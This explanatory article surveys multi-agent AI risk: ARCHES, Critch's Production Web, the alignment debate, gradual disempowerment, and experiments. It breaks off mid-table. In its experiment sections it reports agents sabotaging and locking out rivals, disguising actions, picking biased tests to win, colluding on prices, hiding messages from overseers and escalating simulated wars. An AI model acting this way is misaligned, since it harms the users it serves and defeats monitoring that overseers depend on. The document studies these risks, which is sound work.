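# Multipolar and multi-agent risks from interacting AI systems

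## What multi-agent risk is, and how it differs from the risk of a single AI system

Multi-agent risk is the danger that AI systems cause harm through their interactions, even when no single system is at fault. AI safety researchers have mostly studied one system at a time, often with one person instructing it, and have tried to make that system do what the person wants. Researchers who study multi-agent risk start by asking whether AI systems could together cause a disaster even if each one did what its own user wanted.

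*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. A low-stakes example from the report is an AI assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This benefits the user, but if every household has such an assistant, booking stops working for everybody.

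In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that acts with some autonomy towards a goal, and its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A system has *single-system alignment* if it reliably tries to do what its own principal wants. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, so that an aligned system must also do what is good. Hammond and colleagues use the narrower sense, which allows an aligned system to book every table in town for its principal. A system that was aligned in the broader sense presumably would not do this.

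A world is *multipolar* if several AI-enabled powers coexist in it and none dominates, and *unipolar* if one does. The terms come from international relations, according to an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum (2021). "Multipolar" strictly means having more than two centres of power, though some writers use it for any number above one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the extreme unipolar case is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton has no rival of equal power, but the many AI systems under it could still interfere with one another.

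### One or many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) approach the problem through *delegation*, in which people hand tasks or decisions to AI systems. They review twenty-nine lines of technical research and consider how each might affect humanity's survival. They sort cases by how many people delegate and to how many systems, and name each case in that order.

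| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | *Single/single*: a chief executive hands work to one AI assistant | *Single/multi*: a company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| **Several people or organisations** | *Multi/single*: a committee oversees one powerful system | *Multi/multi*: two self-driving cars meet, each with its own passenger |

An organisation counts as one "person" if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat them as one. Programs count as separate systems when each runs on its own real or virtual hardware, with fast internal connections and only slow ones to the rest.

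Safety measures that work for one system can fail for several. Critch and Krueger point out that a hospital is in little danger if one doctor takes a sick day, but not if all of them take the same day. Similarly, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each machine in a fleet may be unsafe when all of them use it at once. The word "alignment" also becomes ambiguous when applied to a collection of systems. It could mean that each system serves its own principal, or that the collection as a whole behaves well, and the first does not obviously lead to the second.

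Critch and Krueger question studying only the single/single case because of a prediction about incentives, which they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a laboratory learns how to make one powerful system serve one person well. Outsiders will want a share of control. The builders may disagree about how to use the system, particularly if they never quite expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger therefore expect there to be many principals and many systems soon after the first success.

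If that is right, good research on single AI systems can do harm. It helps later research on many systems, because understanding how systems interact requires understanding each one. But it also makes systems ready to sell, and firms may release them before anyone has studied how they behave together. Societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but they could not learn from a mistake that caused human extinction.

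How much this matters depends on whether people could manage the interactions by ordinary means. Critch and Krueger offer one hopeful example and one worrying one. The hopeful example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after the scientific discovery. The worrying one is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes. Critch and Krueger attribute the crash to the trading algorithms of competing firms. That is probably too strong, since Hammond and colleagues cite later studies in which the algorithms made the crash worse but did not start it. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much less time people had to respond to the crash. Critch and Krueger do not predict which case the future will resemble, but they argue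 that it would be wise to work on multi/multi delegation before the world needs the results.

### From lost work to extinction

Two of the dangers in ARCHES do not require an AI system to go rogue, and both start from developments that many people would welcome. The argument relies on the concept of *prepotence*, which Critch and Krueger introduce. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people, even in full agreement, could then stop or reverse the change. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore make it uninhabitable for people if they went on long enough and nobody guided them with human survival in mind.

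Economic displacement could lead to human extinction as follows. Idealistic founders set up corporations that AI systems run without human staff, hoping to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. These corporations outcompete ordinary ones. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, people have nothing left to trade for influence over what it does. The machine economy is then prepotent as a whole, though perhaps no single company in it is. Nobody in particular decided to deploy it, so nobody was responsible for making it safe, and its resource use or waste could end human life as a side effect.

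Human enfeeblement is a less direct risk because it makes other catastrophes more likely rather than being a catastrophe of the same kind. If machines take over most physical and mental labour, people's strength and judgement may decline. They and their institutions would then be worse at managing the hazardous technologies, including AI, that earlier generations left them.

The displacement story is weakest in explaining how people would lose their leverage. People don't get power only from their labour. They also own companies, pass laws and command armies. The scenario requires all of these sources of power to fail too, and Critch and Krueger say little about how that would happen. In 2021, Critch returned to stories of this type and argued that aligning each system with its own principal would not prevent such outcomes.

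### Three ways to fail

Critch and Krueger distinguish cases by how many parties are involved, while Hammond and colleagues sort groups of agents by two features. The first is whether outsiders want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or to compete, as in a market. The second is whether the agents' goals are identical, mixed (partly shared and partly at odds) or completely opposed.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate when cooperation is desirable and the agents' goals are identical. *Conflict* is the same failure when their goals are mixed. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents when it is undesirable. No category covers completely opposed goals, because every gain for one agent is then an equal loss for another, and cooperation can achieve nothing.

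Two small games make the definitions exact. In the first, two self-driving cars approach each other on a narrow road. Each scores 1, the best available score, if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The cars have identical goals, and they fail when one keeps left and the other keeps right. Cars that choose by tossing a coin will fail half the time and average 0.5. Cars from two countries with opposite rules will fail every time they meet, although each always scores 1 with cars from its own country and would pass a safety test there.

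Two rowers in the same boat have strictly identical goals if neither cares who gets the credit, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not, because each wants to be the one who wins it. When goals are identical, a single message can solve the problem. If one car signals "left", it has no reason to lie, and the other has no reason not to follow. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communicating takes too many resources.

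The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, act for different principals, and each can cooperate or defect. In each cell, the first number is the score for A's principal and the second is the score for B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A serves its principal faithfully. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each principal gets 1 when each could have had 3. The result is a failure even though both agents have single-system alignment. A message doesn't help here as it did on the road, because an agent that promises to cooperate does better for its principal by breaking the promise.

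Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents with mixed goals, that lies off the Pareto frontier. An outcome is on the frontier if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Of the four outcomes here, only 1/1 is off it, since a move to 3/3 would help both principals. The lopsided 5/0 is on it because any change would leave the winner worse off. This definition is narrower than the everyday word in that it counts only waste and ignores unfairness. It is also much broader, because it covers not only wars and lawsuits but also fishing fleets that empty a lake without quarrelling.

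One possible way out is peculiar to AI, because many agents may be near copies of one another, running on the same underlying model. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing its own copy should expect the copy to choose as it does. On this view, the only possible outcomes are 3/3 and 1/1, so the agent should cooperate. The reasoning is controversial, and it offers little help when the agents are built differently from one another.

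The same table can also describe collusion. If A and B are the pricing programs of two rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the payoffs stay the same, but customers outside the table pay the higher prices that produce the 3/3 outcome. That outcome is now the failure, and 1/1 is the competition that the market is supposed to produce. The programs can collude without a secret agreement, and perhaps without intent, if each learns that high prices are profitable. Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to check another, because the check does little once the two cooperate.

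Conflict and collusion may persist even if agents become capable enough to avoid miscoordination. Both arise from a tension between the agents' goals and what others need from them, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

### What makes failure likelier

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (abilities or goals that a group has but none of its members has alone), and multi-agent security. Most of these dynamics had not yet appeared when the work came out in February 2025, according to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement.

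Multi-agent risk is different from "collective superintelligence", a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An EA Forum entry defines collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform every current cognitive system in many broad fields. The term describes a level of ability, which people might put to good use. Multi-agent risk doesn't require that level of ability, because two ordinary agents are enough for a conflict.

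*Selection pressures* are the forces that determine which traits of AI agents persist. Training is one, because it adjusts a model step by step towards a better score. The choices of developers, customers and regulators are another, because they determine which models people copy or abandon. The prisoner's dilemma shows how such choices can go wrong. Suppose agents meet at random, and half always cooperate while the other half always defect. A cooperator averages 1.5 and a defector averages 3, so principals who compare results will switch to defectors. When only one agent in ten cooperates, the averages are 0.3 and 1.4, so defectors are still ahead. Eventually every agent defects and scores 1, although some pairs earned 3 each at the start. This happens without any principal wanting a hostile agent, because each picks the kind with the better record.

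Competition plausibly led evolution to favour vengefulness, aggression and deceit in humans. Hammond and colleagues worry that competition could also favour these traits in AI agents, and much faster, because developers can change software without waiting for a new generation. But agents trained in settings where cooperation is rewarded are more likely to learn to cooperate.

An agent makes a *commitment* when it binds itself to a course of action so that it cannot back out, or would be worse off if it did. The commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through. Credible commitments can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, A can bind itself to match B's choice and let B know this before B moves. B's principal then gets 3 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so B cooperates and both principals get 3.

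But an agent can use the same power for extortion. Suppose A binds itself to a harsher rule, under which it cooperates only half the time if B cooperates and always defects if B defects. B averages 1.5 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so if B serves its principal faithfully, it gives in, and A's principal gets an average of 4. If both agents bind themselves to such rules before either learns of the other's, neither can meet the other's terms, and both may carry out their threats and get 1 each.

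Real commitments such as these can be far more dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Such a threat deters best when no one can call it off, so principals who want their threats believed have a reason to hand the decision to a machine and remove the person who might have recognised a false alarm.

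## Would aligning each AI system prevent a collective disaster?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that serve their principals faithfully leave both principals worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Some researchers think humanity could similarly drift into extinction even if every AI system served its principal faithfully. Others think the systems would foresee the danger, warn the people they serve and help them avoid it.

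*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) argues for the first view with several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Several alignment researchers disputed the post in the comments on LessWrong, the discussion site where it appeared.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) for a social process that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people may be in front at different times. Talking the whole group out of going may be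 easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

Critch suspects that on some routes to an AI disaster, aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that keep the process going.

His main illustration is the Production Web. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and rival technology companies use it to build management software. The software analyzes a firm's finances, workflows and internal messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing the chief executive, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

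The most automated companies negotiate fastest and start to trade heavily with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, and together they form a self-sufficient web. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

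Up to this point most people are better off, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Each company roughly maximises production in its sector, but its real goals are encoded in large, opaque networks trained to produce profitable habits. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawsuits fail because courts judge competition cases mainly by the effect on consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

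Critch tells the story twice more with the parts rearranged.

| Version | Work that machines take over first | How the companies escape control |
|---|---|---|
| **1a** | Management, then engineering | They abandon banks for digital currencies, and auditors lose track |
| **1b** | Engineering, then management | As in 1a |
| **1c** | Management, then engineering | Banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract the companies |

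In version 1c, governments demand detailed reports, and some people call for a shutdown. But countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones, and governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

All three versions end the same way because the pressure to produce is the same in each. A firm that automates its engineers or its managers gains an advantage, and its rivals have to respond. Critch calls this pressure a control loop. It keeps favouring faster production, and people are slow. He would still like work on individual systems to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. He would also like to ease the competition and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. He considers both kinds of measure valuable and "arguably necessary".

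The three versions explain the concept well, but Critch wrote all three endings, so they are not evidence that the real economy behaves this way. A later LessWrong reviewer, who warmly recommended the post, noted that the stories assume companies always make the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may revolt.

### What counts as an aligned company

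Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the companies in the story are misaligned. A company whose AI systems were faithful to its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as much as it could, but for the shareholders' benefit. If oxygen ran short, its AI chief executive should work as hard to secure oxygen for them as to secure electricity, and it should have told the board about the problem long before. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but in Christiano's view it does not explain why the proceeds stop reaching the owners.

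Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an AI chief executive that meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they have no agreement to stop, and competition law may prevent one.

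He also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one. 0.9999 is close to 1, but raised to the power of a million it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. This calculation applies if a million decisions must all go well, each has a one in 10,000 chance of going badly, and the failures are independent. If people can repair mistakes, the same failure rate means about a hundred repairs. If many companies run copies of one system, their failures will not be independent, because the copies share the same faults. The calculation shows that "nearly aligned" may not be good enough, but not how fast an economy would drift.

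Christiano disagreed that the AI chief executive was only slightly misaligned. He saw it as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because it keeps its principal content from day to day while drifting ever further from what the principal really wants.

Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that reliably tries to do what its principal wants, Christiano is right that a system that lets its shareholders suffocate isn't aligned. But the boards in Critch's scenario could get into trouble even with perfectly faithful systems. A board that keeps holding meetings when its rivals have stopped loses business without slowing the rivals down. Christiano agreed that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining. How dangerous this is depends on how much a company loses by continuing to look after people.

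### The cost of looking after people

Christiano thought the cost of spending more on human needs was very small. In his example, owners on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner saves 95% and spends more on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Even that looks too pessimistic. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to saving, the owner's wealth grows at 0.95/0.99, or about 96%, of the economy's rate. When the economy grows 10,000-fold, the owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000^(0.95/0.99)), so the owner's share falls to about 69% of what it was. Christiano added that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

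The calculation deals with owners who consume more, whereas Critch's companies may earn a lower return on everything they invest because consulting people slows their decisions. In the same model, an owner whose wealth grows at 90% of the economy's rate keeps about 40% of the original share, and one whose wealth grows at half the rate keeps 1%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much human oversight slows a company down, which neither side measured. A falling share also matters more for goods whose supply does not grow with the economy, such as farmland. An owner who becomes a hundred times richer can buy plenty of manufactured goods but may still lose farmland to richer bidders.

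Critch had another reason to expect the production-minded companies to win. A group whose members share one simple goal may cooperate more easily than a group with mixed human values, and so overwhelm it. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that freely shares its methods with Chinese competitors makes less money, so competition should eliminate such sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. But companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal, so the example does not show that production-minded companies have an advantage.

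### Whether anyone could stop it

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that a handful of governments could stop such a process and would want to. He put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The world total appears to be adjusted for differences in local prices, while the national figures are not. Measured the same way, these countries had well over half of the world economy. Shulman pointed out that these governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

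If AI advisers would not lie to these governments about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would know that it would kill them too. The governments would be few enough to reach a bargain, and strong enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman allowed that small firms or countries might match the great powers before anyone could block them. He also allowed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

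Critch doubted that the danger would ever look urgent enough to make leaders negotiate. A business culture focused only on growth could spread gradually in one of two rival powers. By the time the other power began to feel threatened, the first power's leaders would be too weak to suppress this culture, and the rival would end up copying it. People could plausibly miss such a slow change, but it is less clear why capable and honest advisers would, since they could project the trend forward. The scenario is more plausible if the advisers are poor forecasters or the leaders ignore them.

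Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, suggested that people who had solved single-system alignment could ask their aligned but uncooperative systems to design cooperative ones. The systems might even have a reason to convert themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Suppose an agent that always defects switches to cooperating only with agents that have verifiably adopted the same rule. It still gets 1 against a plain defector, but it gets 3 against an agent like itself. If a fraction *p* of the agents it meets have switched, it averages 1 + 2*p*, while a plain defector meeting the same agents gets 1. Switching therefore raises an agent's expected score if there is any chance that others have switched.

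This works only if agents can check one another's rules and do so before the race has gone too far. Kosoy asked for more research and said only that reducing cooperation to single-system alignment was plausible.

The two sides ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. They still disagreed about where an extra researcher would do more good. Christiano and Shah favoured alignment. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to follow instructions, so he favoured research on bargaining among companies and countries.

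In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at 3% or less. Both estimates were well below his estimates from about three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Production Web does not fully explain why owners, voters and governments would lose their power over the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the main successor to the story, gives a broader explanation. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. These threats lose their force as AI systems take over the work of companies and government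 offices, and produce more of what people read and watch. A state administered by AI systems may be very efficient and have little need for its citizens to take part.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would prevent a collective disaster. They argue that existing trends and incentives are enough to cause one, even without a sudden leap in AI abilities or a hostile system.

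The 2021 dispute then came up again. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected people with wise and faithful AI advisers to ask where things were heading and to change course if the answer was bad. One reply was that an adviser trained to be harmless might identify the problem but refuse to help people overturn the institutions responsible. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated". It gives more weight to a version in which the systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power. That version resembles Critch's boardroom story and gives little support to the stronger claim that people would lose control even if every system were faithful.

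Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only strengthens the danger, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely, because people interpret new technologies, organise around them and sometimes reject them. The Production Web is open to the same criticism, although version 1c includes people who demand a shutdown. Resistance may not make the future safer, however. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

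### What experts expect by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in this one.

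On average, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% with these precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among them, so their average estimate was between 5% and 10%. It was probably higher without the precautions, since the experts thought precautions would make every risk less severe.

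These figures are not comparable with Critch's 10%, because the survey's definition of a catastrophe included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

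A separate entry in the survey, "competitive dynamics", covers developers and states who may release unsafe systems because they are racing to build and deploy AI. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe without further precautions. The race resembles the pressure on Critch's boards, but the harm could come from a single badly tested system, so the figure is not an estimate of multi-agent risk. The experts' estimate fell to 7% with precautions, one of the largest drops in the survey. This may mean they think people can do something about the race, though a high estimate also has more room to fall.

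## Do capable AI agents still fail to coordinate or end up in conflict?

Shulman and Kosoy expected capable systems that serve their principals faithfully to foresee a collective disaster or design their own ways of cooperating. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents improve, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. Experiments that compare weaker models with stronger ones can test both predictions, but many of the available experiments don't do this.

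### When agents share a goal

Hammond and colleagues ran a small test of miscoordination between AI drivers. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they move left. A separate model described each traffic scene, and the two trained copies chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

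The trained copies failed much as cars from two countries with opposite driving rules would. The test cannot show how often this will happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately taught the copies opposite habits and used GPT-3.5, which was already outdated when they published the result in 2025.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested groups of its own Claude models. The easiest task was to search for security flaws in fifteen open-source software projects. Forty-five agents got identical instructions and a forum where they could share tips and review one another's findings. A separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new.

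A group of agents running on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (small chunks of text). Agents working alone in assigned folders found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the folders assigned to the solo agents. Within those folders, the two methods were about equally efficient. A group running on the less capable Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

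Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game together in twelve hours, a task where, unlike in a bug search, one agent's mistake can spoil another's work. All the games were bad, and giving the agents assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference. In groups of 80, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

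Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system flooded it with 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. This weakens the hope that near copies will cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does.

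The clearest gain from a stronger model came in a test of pooling information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but the facts that each agent held alone together favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time across 400 trials. Groups running on the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in communicating those facts.

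These results mostly support the prediction that agents miscoordinate less as they become more capable. But the improvement is uneven, and some of it comes from agents avoiding one another.

### When their instructions clash

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and each started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

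Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work and protect its own. Some agents locked the others out of the system or disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in.

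More capable agents were not simply more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before negotiating, and in some runs they then reversed the lockout and agreed a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the others abandoned the jobs their users had given them.

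Both sides of the dispute over alignment can cite this experiment. Someone who asks for a program in a new language presumably does not want colleagues' work sabotaged, so Christiano could reasonably call the sabotage ordinary misalignment. But even three perfectly faithful agents would have had instructions that could not all be carried out, and would have needed a way to discover the conflict and settle it. The strongest model usually found one, but it was working with copies of itself. Agents built by rival companies may find it harder.

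### Using up a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another without fighting. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a set of simulations in which AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They tested fifteen language models, and Hammond and colleagues report that even the best model prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines when such failures begin. Four copies of one model play households that produce spare electricity by day and need more at night. Each can fill its own battery, cut its use, or add to and draw from a shared reserve. The researchers tell each agent to keep its own supply running. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others take.

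The reserve refills much as a fish stock does. If it holds *S* units and has room for *K*, it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) per round, where *r* sets the speed. The gain peaks at *rK*/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied *r* so that the households' demand was below this peak, equal to it, or 1.1 or 1.2 times it.

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand stayed within the peak, and all overdrew it when demand went higher. When demand was 1.2 times the peak, their requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak, so they hardly held back. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had dropped below the level at which it refills fastest, and from then on taking more also slowed the refill.

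The researchers then calculated that a planner serving all four households would have preserved the reserve, and so would four purely selfish households if each valued the next round's supply at 95% of the current round's. The agents acted as if the future hardly mattered, which harmed their own interests. They were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting.

That result supports the optimists, since better planning alone could solve the problem. But two of the three models are small, low-cost versions, and the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest models plan further ahead. Other research that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review gives some reason to doubt the optimists. In experiments from 2025, stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in a 2026 study capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

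### When agents cooperate too well

In markets, the problem is too much coordination. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit from selling it. Suppose three sellers pay 10 and charge 15. Each earns 5 per sale and gets a third of the customers. A seller that cuts its price by a penny earns 4.99 per sale and gets all the customers until the others respond. Competition should therefore push prices down towards 10.

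When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list, so a ban on private messages would not have protected the customers.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found the algorithms raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. These algorithms were much simpler than today's language models.

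It is harder to say whether collusion gets worse with capability, because Anthropic did not compare models in the pricing game. The best evidence comes from an experiment, described by Hammond and colleagues, in which researchers told one model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it and an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time. This fits the prediction that stronger agents will be harder to police. But the researchers had asked for secrecy, so the experiment measured the models' ability to hide messages, not their inclination to collude.

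### Flash wars and binding threats

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons. In one version, each country sets its system to destroy the enemy automatically if it detects an attack. In the other, human officers read the system's reports and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a system malfunctions and everyone dies. Human involvement does not help if the officers have orders to act on whatever the system reports. Critch blames the practice of deterring threats with threats, which is the same in both versions.

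A commenter on the post described a version without serious misalignment. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly think are experts in war. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats and honestly tell the leaders that this is the safest policy. Then something sets off the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, because a system powerful enough to be given this role should be able to forecast the risk. A war might still happen, but it should not come as a surprise. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and assume it was equally good at this one. Once a war had started, they might also fear that taking back control would put them at a disadvantage.

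The disagreement matters because threats like the Soviet "Dead Hand" deter best when nobody can call them off, which also makes a false alarm deadly. Suppose two countries have fully automatic systems, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^100, or almost 10%. The threat is worth making only if it prevents more danger than false alarms create.

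A person who can cancel the launch would lower the risk, but people with that power do not always use it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't observe AI systems in a real nuclear crisis, so they simulate one. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight invented countries. All five models escalated, even when the scenario began neutrally, though peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar results in twelve newer models. In that study, better reasoning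 did not reduce the danger.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

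The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. A game against itself counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
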